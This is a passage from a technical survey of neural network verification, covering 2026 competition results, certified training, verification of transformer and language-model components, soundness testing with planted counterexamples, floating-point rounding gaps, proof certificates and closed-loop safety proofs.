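| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

SuperSimple tries to prove properties using only linear bounds, without splitting a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more advanced methods help mainly with proving properties valid.

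The percentages depend heavily on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence-classifier benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each, while several image benchmarks leave out problems that basic linear bounds can solve. α,β-CROWN settled every problem in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 problems it didn't settle, 190 came from five image classification benchmarks.

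Vibecheck is unusual because an AI system wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines zonotopes, stars, optimised linear bounds and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound search on a GPU. It scored highest or joint-highest on 15 benchmarks and received no penalties for incorrect answers. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which had both competed before, each settled over 400 fewer problems than Vibecheck.

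α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues evaluated seven tools. The main track had only 16 benchmarks that year, so the two years' totals don't show how much the tools have improved.

### Why parameter count misleads

Some of the smallest networks in the competition were among the hardest to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
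| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

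PyRAT proved 15 properties of VGG-16 but none of the 275-parameter network. All eight of its verdicts on the smaller network were counterexamples. The task for that network is to prove, in less than half a minute on average, that a controller stabilises a drone throughout a ring-shaped region of states.

The number of inputs determines whether input splitting is practical. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them 0, but only two inputs. α,β-CROWN also settled 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs vary.

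A small input region can make even a large network easy to verify. One benchmark tests classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects in a room as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The properties for VGG-16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Changing only one pixel leaves few neurons unstable.

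The type of activation function also affects whether a network can be verified. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, which use the discontinuous sign function as an activation. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, and the other nine remain undecided.

We can isolate the effect of unstable neurons by making some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing its outputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program ReluSplitter does this to create harder test problems.

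The running example shows why this makes verification harder. If x1 is between 0.8 and 1 and x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, both neurons are always on, and linear bounds give the exact maximum output, 2. For these inputs, we can replace the first neuron with two others:

h1 = ReLU(z1 − 0.9) − ReLU(0.9 − z1) + 0.9

The right-hand side always equals z1, so the output is unchanged. But z1 ranges from 0.6 to 1.2, so both new neurons are unstable. Even with the best slopes, linear bounds now prove only y ≤ 2.15.

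α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which includes both original and rewritten networks. PyRAT settled 94, and SuperSimple settled 52.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Ordinary training reduces a network's error on each training example. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around each example and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. With interval bounds, this error is calculated from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. Training this way favours networks with tight bounds on such regions, so verifying them takes fewer splits.

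This usually reduces accuracy, because loose bounds penalise the network for outputs it never produces. In the running example, suppose we reduce both output weights equally until interval bounds can prove y ≤ 1.5. The interval for each neuron extends to 2, so we have to reduce the weights from 1 to 0.375. As the previous section showed, the property is already valid when both weights are 0.75. At 0.375, the largest output is 0.75, half of what the property allows.

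Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a competition benchmark based on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with training on attacked images. Before selecting the problems, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
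|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out, which alone took about 35 days of machine time.

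Training for robustness to input changes greatly reduces accuracy. Classifiers trained only for accuracy routinely exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, while the networks trained for changes of up to 8/255 reach less than 58%. But verifying these networks produced far fewer timeouts than verifying the ones trained for 2/255, even though the input regions were four times as wide in every direction. So a larger input region doesn't always make verification harder if we also train the network for that region.

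The timeouts also make it difficult to compare networks. For changes of up to 2/255, the wide network was proved robust on a smaller percentage of images than the standard one. But if every property that timed out were valid, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%, so we can't tell from these results which is more robust.

The competition used 60 of these properties, which Kaulen chose to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 38 within the shorter time limits, and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the properties, so verifying even networks trained for verification can require much more than basic linear bounds.

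### Transformers

Transformers are the basis of modern language models and many image models. Their attention layers compute scores by multiplying pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. An operation called softmax then uses exponentials and division to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Neither step is piecewise linear, so splitting doesn't make the analysis exact, as is also the case with sigmoids.

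The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny by modern standards, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. Each property allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, and tools had 100 seconds per problem.

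α,β-CROWN had 123 proofs, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, won the benchmark by answering "valid" on all 200 problems. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the team had removed nearly every image for which an attack found a counterexample. The team warns that the benchmark may therefore miss incorrect "valid" verdicts.

Some networks with transformer layers are much larger, including some of the image generators. But only five inputs vary in those problems, compared with 3,072 for the two classifiers.

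### Parts of language models

No experiment described here proves a property of a whole modern language model, but tools can verify a smaller network that uses a language model's output. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, a language model converts a sentence and various rewordings of it into lists of numbers. The tools verify a small classifier, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, on the smallest box that contains those lists. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 problems and found the property invalid in 662. These verdicts apply only to the classifier, not to the language model.

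Ladner and Althoff verified sparse autoencoders for five language models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 2B (2.6 billion). The autoencoder for a single layer of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B converts 2,048 values into 131,072 features and back, which takes about 537 million weights, nearly four times as many as VGG-16 has. But it has only one nonlinear layer, so errors can't build up from layer to layer. Ladner and Althoff's method also avoids storing the full set of possible features. Verification took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

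To define the input region, they recorded the model's internal values at one word of a sentence and at the same word in paraphrases of that sentence. They then took the smallest box containing these values. For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the median results were:

| Paraphrase | Largest error an attack found | Smallest error limit they could prove |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
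| Every earlier content word replaced by a synonym | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The gap between the two numbers grows from a factor of about 4 to about 10 as the paraphrases become more extensive. Training one GPT-2 autoencoder to take the verifier's bounds into account reduced its provable error limit by about 90%, but made it slightly worse at reproducing the original values on unaltered sentences.

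The proofs for separate layers can't yet be combined, because each layer's box comes from recorded examples and may leave out values that earlier layers could produce for other inputs in the original region. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of layers separately and checking that its output set fits inside the next block's input region. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can currently handle are about five times too small.

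Attention scores contain products of inputs, so *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing their coefficients to be multiplied. It tests whether findings about attention still hold after small changes, in the first two layers of GPT-2 and the second layer of GPT-2 medium. In the first layer of GPT-2, with changes of up to 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of cases, compared with 8.5% for intervals and 0.2% for CROWN. The paper reports that 44.8% of cases remained stable under attack. A sound method can't certify more cases than are stable, so if this method is sound, the 85.4% and 44.8% figures must be based on different criteria.

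In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers also introduced ZonoGPT, which aims to provide a suitable set representation for large GPT models.

### Using several GPUs

GPU memory also limits the size of network a verifier can handle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two techniques used to train large models to spread the work across two GPUs.

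Tensor parallelism divides both the network's weights and the tables of numbers that linear bound propagation produces among GPUs. In a test on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about 1.07 billion weights, it reduced the memory needed on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. The test measured memory use, so it doesn't show that verifiers can prove useful properties of networks this large. In deeper networks, the method uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons, which makes the results looser. On one MNIST network, the output bounds moved by almost 800.

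Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer when the verifier uses it. It gives the same bounds as a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

But this second technique saved no memory during branch and bound on an MNIST network. The network's weights take up 1.5 MB, while the adjustable slopes of its linear bounds take up about 1.5 GB. The slopes need this much space because the verifier works on thousands of cases at once and stores separate slopes for each. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights likewise needed about 1 GB on each GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

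### Probabilistic guarantees for larger networks

When we can't prove a property of a network, we can still estimate how the network behaves on random inputs. NNV3, the verifier that Tumlin and colleagues describe, does this with a statistical method called conformal inference. The method only needs to run the network on samples, so its computing time depends on how long each run takes, not on the number of unstable neurons. One application is to large networks that label each pixel of a lung X-ray.

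In its simplest form, the method runs the network on n random inputs from X and records the largest output. Suppose we then draw one more input in the same way. Ignoring ties, each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to give the largest output, so the new output exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 samples, this probability is at most 1%, however large the network is. It is an average over all the samples we might have drawn, and it applies only if future inputs follow the same distribution, which inputs chosen by an attacker would not.

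The property can be invalid even when the guarantee is correct. In the running example, about one input in 400 violates y ≤ 1.99. If we draw 99 random inputs, there is a 78% chance that none is a counterexample. We could then report that a new random input satisfies the property with probability at least 99%. This would be true, since the actual probability is about 99.75%, but y ≤ 1.99 would still be invalid.

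## Can a verdict of valid be trusted?

Anyone can check an "invalid" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but there is usually no such check for a "valid" verdict, which can be wrong for three reasons. The method may be flawed, so that even a program without bugs would give wrong answers. The program may have a bug. Or the verdict may be true of the network as a function on real numbers but false of the software in use, which rounds its results.

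Some published methods are flawed. For example, Liang and colleagues' condition for checking only the boundary of the input region is too weak in three or more dimensions. If proofs are formalised, as Mao and colleagues did in Lean, proof-checking software can catch such mistakes before anyone builds a verifier on them, but it can't catch bugs in a verifier that someone then writes by hand.

### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

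To test a verifier for bugs, we need invalid properties that it might wrongly report as valid. These must be hard to refute, because if a quick attack finds a counterexample, the verifier returns "invalid" without running the code that computes bounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the 206 counterexamples in SoundnessBench hard for attacks to find.

They trained each network towards two conflicting goals. One part of the training made the network misclassify the chosen inputs, but only by a small margin, because a larger error would have been easier for an attack to find. The other part attacked the network and corrected it wherever an attack succeeded. Each correction tended to undo earlier ones, so they kept the 300 most recent attacks on each input and trained against all of them. The surviving counterexamples are very small targets. On one network, whose input regions extend 0.5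 in each direction, changing a counterexample's values by about 0.0003 was typically enough to restore the correct class.

Zhou and colleagues then ran seven versions of four verifiers, allowing 100 seconds per problem. They mixed in problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers couldn't assume every property was invalid. The table gives the number of planted counterexamples that each version missed while answering "valid".

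| Verifier | Networks with average pooling (20 planted) | Tanh networks (18 planted) | Vision transformers (20 planted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | Not supported |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | Not supported |

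No version gave a false "valid" verdict on the other 148 planted counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in its treatment of average pooling. A pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. Suppose a layer receives four numbers in a row and averages them in pairs. If the window moves two places at a time, there are two averages, but if it moves one place at a time, there are three. Bounds for the first layer say nothing reliable about the second. The library gave no warning when its assumption was false. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

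This bug also shows why agreement between two verifiers that a property is valid is weak evidence when both got their bounds from the same library. SuperSimple, the basic tool in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA.

Giving no false verdicts on SoundnessBench is only modest evidence that a tool is sound. PyRAT gave none, but it also found none of the planted counterexamples, so it left all those problems undecided. On one of the networks affected by the pooling bug, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no false verdicts on ten planted counterexamples, so the tests did not reveal the bug there.

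### The transformer benchmark of 2023

The errors of the 2023 version of Marabou had already affected that year's competition. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, and Marabou returned "valid" on all of it. No other tool found a counterexample to any of the properties, so the competition had no direct way to challenge the result. Marabou's verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in its use of an external solver. Its developers suspect the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

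SoundnessBench would have exposed the problem at once, since the same version of Marabou wrongly answered "valid" on 19 of the 20 transformer problems in SoundnessBench. In 2026, ACT answered "valid" on the whole transformer benchmark, which raises a similar doubt, and no tool has refuted any of those answers.

### Penalties in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the answers that cost each tool points in the main track.

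| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Nearly all the benchmarks it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on the benchmark with hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on classifiers of distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
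| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | The benchmark with hidden counterexamples |

These numbers combine wrong verdicts with "invalid" verdicts that lacked an acceptable counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's total is the clearest example. Its developer, David Shriver, reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of the tool's counterexamples. A bug like that doesn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network, because it affects only "invalid" verdicts.

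For the other tools, the totals sometimes narrow down the cause of the penalties. The benchmark of distorted digits has 64 valid properties and 8 invalid ones. ACT earned points for all 64 valid properties and for one counterexample, so its seven penalties there were all for invalid properties. The published totals don't show whether it called those properties valid or submitted faulty counterexamples.

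Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright received no penalties. That is encouraging, but a false "valid" verdict is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. For benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU, the organisers plan to explore checking verdicts against those answers in future competitions.

Developers can also build a quick check into the verifier. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the bounds it has computed. If a bug in a verifier produced the bound y ≤ 1.8 for the running example, a single run at (1, 0) would expose it, because the output there is 2. But the check can miss an error that affects only a few inputs, just as testing can miss a counterexample.

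### Why rounding changes the output

A verifier with no bugs can still prove something about the wrong function. Most software stores a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent 16,777,216 (2^24) but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. The order of operations then matters:

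(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The precision matters too, since the 64-bit format gives 1 in both cases.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that the order of these additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together. The order can also vary from run to run. The same network file can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines.

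Rounding affects even the running example, where the property y ≤ 2 is valid for the exact network with a minimum margin of 0. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 5/2^26 (about 0.00000007), the exact output is 2, but in 32-bit arithmetic both weighted sums round up slightly. If the program also adds h1 and h2 in 32 bits, it rounds the total back to 2. If it adds them in 64 bits, the output is about 2.00000006, which violates the property.

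The properties y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5 still hold despite rounding, because rounding in the network's three additions shifts the output by less than 0.000001. In general, a proof also covers the deployed network if the margin is larger than the total rounding error. Bounding that error requires a separate argument, and the bound is useful only if the numbers inside the network stay reasonably small. In the sum above, rounding changed the answer from 1 to 0 because two of the numbers were so large.

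### Proofs that miss the deployed network

Verifiers also round. A carefully designed verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers, for example, say that it accounts for floating-point error when it runs on a CPU.

This protects a proof about the exact network, but not necessarily one about the deployed network. Suppose a verifier bounds the sum above in the second order. Every step is exact, so it correctly concludes that the sum is 1, but a deployed network that adds in the first order outputs 0. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network might give. They proved that interval bounds, and the more elaborate methods that reduce to them on simple sums, can be theoretically sound without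 being practically sound.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had shown earlier that the gap can matter for trained networks. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on classifiers of digits and small photographs. MIPVerify declared the networks robust around some images, but the real software misclassified other images within the permitted distance. Different implementations of the same layer failed on different images. These failures occur where the property is only just valid, so a tiny numerical error is enough to change the class.

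Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. They tested eight verification methods, including β-CROWN in three configurations, and each missed at least two of the four kinds of alteration.

These networks were designed deliberately, so the result doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces similar ones. The result matters most when a proof is the reason for accepting a network from a source we don't trust.

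One remedy is to verify the network for a single, fixed environment. If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules, then interval bounds contain the deployed output. The proof applies only to that environment, and moving the network to different hardware could invalidate it. Covering every possible order looks much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Networks that compute with integers largely avoid the issue, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no total gets too large to store.

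### Verifying the program itself

We could instead verify the code that runs. Software verifiers analyse programs in languages such as C, including how they round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), an activation function that never falls as x rises over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value is 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at 15.000003, three representable numbers higher. A proof that SoftSign is monotone over the real numbers would therefore not hold for the program.

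The benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct verdict for each program is known in advance, although for some of the networks it relies on verdicts from earlier verifiers. The 2024 versions of eight software verifiers were each run for up to 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Tool | Correct | Wrongly called valid | Wrongly called invalid |
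|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a tool was right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. Most errors were false alarms, which waste time but don't create misplaced trust. The larger problem is that the tools scale poorly. On 296 problems with small control networks, CBMC settled 80 and the other tools settled none. ESBMC solved only 16 of 96 problems that encode logical formulas in ReLU networks, whereas four neural network verifiers solved all 100 problems of this kind in the 2026 competition.

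Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC got 231 of the 912 programs right and ten wrong, while the 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong. Tools that model rounding exactly can currently handle only small networks, and most of the larger networks have to be checked with tools that mostly leave rounding out.

Manino and colleagues also give some evidence of how often the difference matters in ordinary cases. They translated competition problems into C and reran the counterexamples that other verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 invalid properties, at least one counterexample still worked. They had no comparable way to check the valid properties, so we don't know how many of those fail in the C version.

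### Checking counterexamples in 2026

Rounding also complicates verdicts of invalid, the only kind that is supposed to be easy to check. The program that reruns a counterexample must round too, so a violation can appear or disappear when the output is very close to the limit.

For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions used for checking, so that a borderline case at least gets the same result every time. They ignored the tools' reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. Under the rules described earlier, the input must be in X exactly, but the recomputed output can fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001 and still count as one.

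In the running example, the property y ≤ 2 is valid, and a tool that proves it gets full points. A tool that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample also gets full points, because the output there is 2, which is within 0.0001 of a violation. A tool that submits x1 = 1.00001 gets no points, even though the output there is above 2, because the property doesn't cover that input.

The tolerance on outputs avoids penalising tools for rounding differences they can't control. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so it can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

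### What a proof certificate contains

A proof certificate lets us check a verdict of "valid". The verifier records why each case of its search contains no counterexample, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, checks the record. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such certificates for verifiers that split the problem into cases and solve linear programmes, and its method works with Marabou.

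The certificate is a tree. Each branching point is a split, such as "neuron 1 is on" or "neuron 1 is off". Each leaf is a case that needed no further splitting, and it carries a list of multipliers. Multipliers are enough because of Farkas' lemma, a classical result. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

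For y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, a certificate assumes that y > 2.5 and refutes this in three cases.

| Case | Output in this case | Inequalities to add, with their multipliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | h2 | 1 × (h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1), ½ × (x1 ≤ 1), ½ × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Both neurons on | 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

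Together with y > 2.5, each total gives the contradiction 2.5 < 2. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms that every split includes both "on" and "off". It doesn't have to search for splits, choose slopes or solve a linear programme. It also doesn't need division, which helps keep its arithmetic accurate.

The first case uses the upper line of the second ReLU, which is correct only because z2 lies between −2 and 2, so the certificate must also justify these bounds. *PICID* (2025) describes how a certificate does this with lemmas. A lemma first uses multipliers to prove one bound, here z2 ≤ 2, and then applies a fixed rule about ReLUs to derive another, here h2 ≤ 2. The new bound can be used in every case below the point where the verifier derived it.

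A false "valid" verdict can't have a certificate that passes a correct checker. If a verifier wrongly reported y ≤ 1.5, its certificate would need multipliers that refute y > 1.5 in every case. None exist for the case with both neurons on, because (1, 0) satisfies all of that case's inequalities. The check would fail at that leaf and alert the user.

### Size and checking time

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* warns that storing a whole certificate may take a lot of memory even for small networks, because its size depends heavily on the number of splits. On ACAS Xu, for example, Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits for each network on which it proved property 1. A certificate for a search of that size would have a similar number of leaves, each with its own multipliers.

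*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method for removing parts of a proof that the final contradiction doesn't need. The method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. Minimization can't guarantee a short proof for every valid property unless NP equals co-NP, which is an open question.

### Who checks the checker?

The checker is also a program and could have bugs, but it is far smaller than a verifier, so proving it correct is realistic. By contrast, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible.

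Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself and is written in C++, which left doubts about its floating-point calculations and its code in general. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The new version comes with formal proofs of the mathematics behind it, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

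This extra assurance makes checking slower. An earlier Imandra version, in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users either use formally verified data structures, which are slower, or save time by accepting some parts of a proof without checking them.

Even a complete check covers only the inequalities in the certificate, so someone still has to make sure that they describe the right network and property. Roy and colleagues note that the lack of a precise meaning for VNN-LIB 1.0 queries hindered work on certificates for this reason. The inequalities also assume exact arithmetic, so a certificate can rule out a flawed method or a bug in the verifier, but not a rounding problem in the deployed network.

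### Which tools produce certificates in 2026?

Marabou has the best-documented system for producing proofs, which supports ReLU and several other piecewise linear activations, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Similar certificates could in principle work for other fast verifiers, because linear bounds on ReLU networks also come from multiplying and adding inequalities. Tools that give only probabilistic guarantees would need a different kind of certificate, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* identifies as an upcoming obstacle.

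Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, and none of the 13 entrants' descriptions mentions certificates. The rules didn't require them, so the competition accepted α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs, including those for VGG-16, without independently checking the reasoning behind them.

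## What does a valid property say about the system in use?

A verifier can prove that f(X) ⊆ Y, but we usually want to know whether the car, aircraft or other system that contains the network is safe. Even if the deployed network matches the verified one, this conclusion needs three more premises:

- The inputs that the network receives in use are in X.
- Every output in Y is acceptable.
- If every single output is acceptable, the whole system behaves safely over time.

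### A car that stays on the road

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give a small example of proving a whole system safe. A neural network steers a car along a straight, 6-metre-wide road in a crosswind. The network takes the current and previous readings of a sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step and each reading is off by at most 0.25 metres.

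The network property covers all pairs of readings within 3.25 metres of the centre. If s is the previous reading, s′ the current one and c the network's output, it requires

−1.25 < c + 2s′ − s < 1.25

To see why this is enough, let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed. At each step, the car moves by v plus the new wind speed w′. Suppose p + v + w is between −2 and 2. The wind changes by at most 1, so the new position p′ is between −3 and 3, which is on the road. The network then adds c to the velocity. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, the new value of p + v + w is

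p′ + (v + c) + w′ = c + 2p′ − p

Sensor errors can make this differ from c + 2s′ − s by at most 0.75, so it is again between −2 and 2. The same argument works at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues checked the network property with the verifier Marabou and wrote the induction over time steps in Agda.

The result still holds only within the limits set for the wind and the sensor. If a gust changes the wind speed by 1.5 in one step, the proof no longer applies. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario because a real car has more complicated surroundings and other goals, such as avoiding obstacles.

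### Do real inputs lie in the input region?

If a controller has only a few inputs, X is often a box, and the system can check each input against it during operation. In the running example, the input (1.5, 0) gives an output of 3, although y ≤ 2.5 is valid on the square. A monitor could detect that x1 is above 1 and switch to a backup controller. But it checks only the numbers that reach the network, so if a faulty sensor reports 0.5 when the true value is 1.5, the monitor won't detect the error.

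Nobody can write down exactly which images a camera will produce. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a small region around each training image. These regions leave out a lot of ordinary variation. If each pixel value may change by one brightness step, making the whole photograph two steps lighter puts it outside the region, and so does almost any one-pixel shift. The regions also contain noise patterns that no camera is likely to produce, so some counterexamples may never occur in practice.

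Text is harder still because sentences don't vary continuously. In the competition's sentence-classifier benchmark, a rewording that wasn't used to build the input box may fall outside it, and almost no point inside the box corresponds to a sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues give a simpler case, an input that is 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Verifiers usually allow every value in between, so they may report a meaningless counterexample at 0.97. Allowing only 0 and 1 avoids this but adds cases to check.

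We can bring the property closer to what an image shows by putting an image generator in front of the network. For example, the generator might turn an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway into a camera image. We can then verify the generator and the steering network together, with a box of positions and headings as the input region. The proof covers every position and heading in the box, but only for the images the generator produces, so it doesn't cover wet tarmac if the generator never produces images of it.

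### Is every permitted output acceptable?

Local robustness requires the predicted class to stay the same across nearby inputs, whether or not that class is correct. If a network misclassifies an image of a stop sign, a proof of robustness around that image shows that the network misclassifies all the nearby images too.

Better specification languages make it easier to write the property we want. In the car example, the network's inputs are readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 in the file that Marabou reads. Vehicle, the language that Daggitt and colleagues developed, lets people write the limit in metres. It translates the same specification into a training objective, a set of verifier queries and a statement in Agda. It also records a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it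 again. CAISAR, another specification language, can send one specification to many verifiers.

We can't use these languages to specify something that nobody knows how to define, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method hard to apply to vision and language. Sometimes we can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can define safety for a self-driving car even if we can't define correct object detection. For example, "the car never hits a pedestrian" doesn't require a description of pedestrians in terms of pixels. But to prove it, we need a model of what the camera records when a pedestrian is there, so we still have the problem of describing the inputs.

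### Following the system over time

A controller's output changes the state of the system, which determines the controller's next input. Closed-loop verification follows this cycle. We start with a set of possible states and compute the network's output set for it. We then feed both sets into a model of the physical system, called the plant model, to get a set that contains every possible next state. This becomes the next input region. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

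Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that over-approximation errors compound in such a loop. We can see this in the earlier toy system, where the state (x1, x2) is followed by (y − 1, x2) and y is the output of the running example. Linear bounds give these results:

| Step | True range of x1 | Computed range of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
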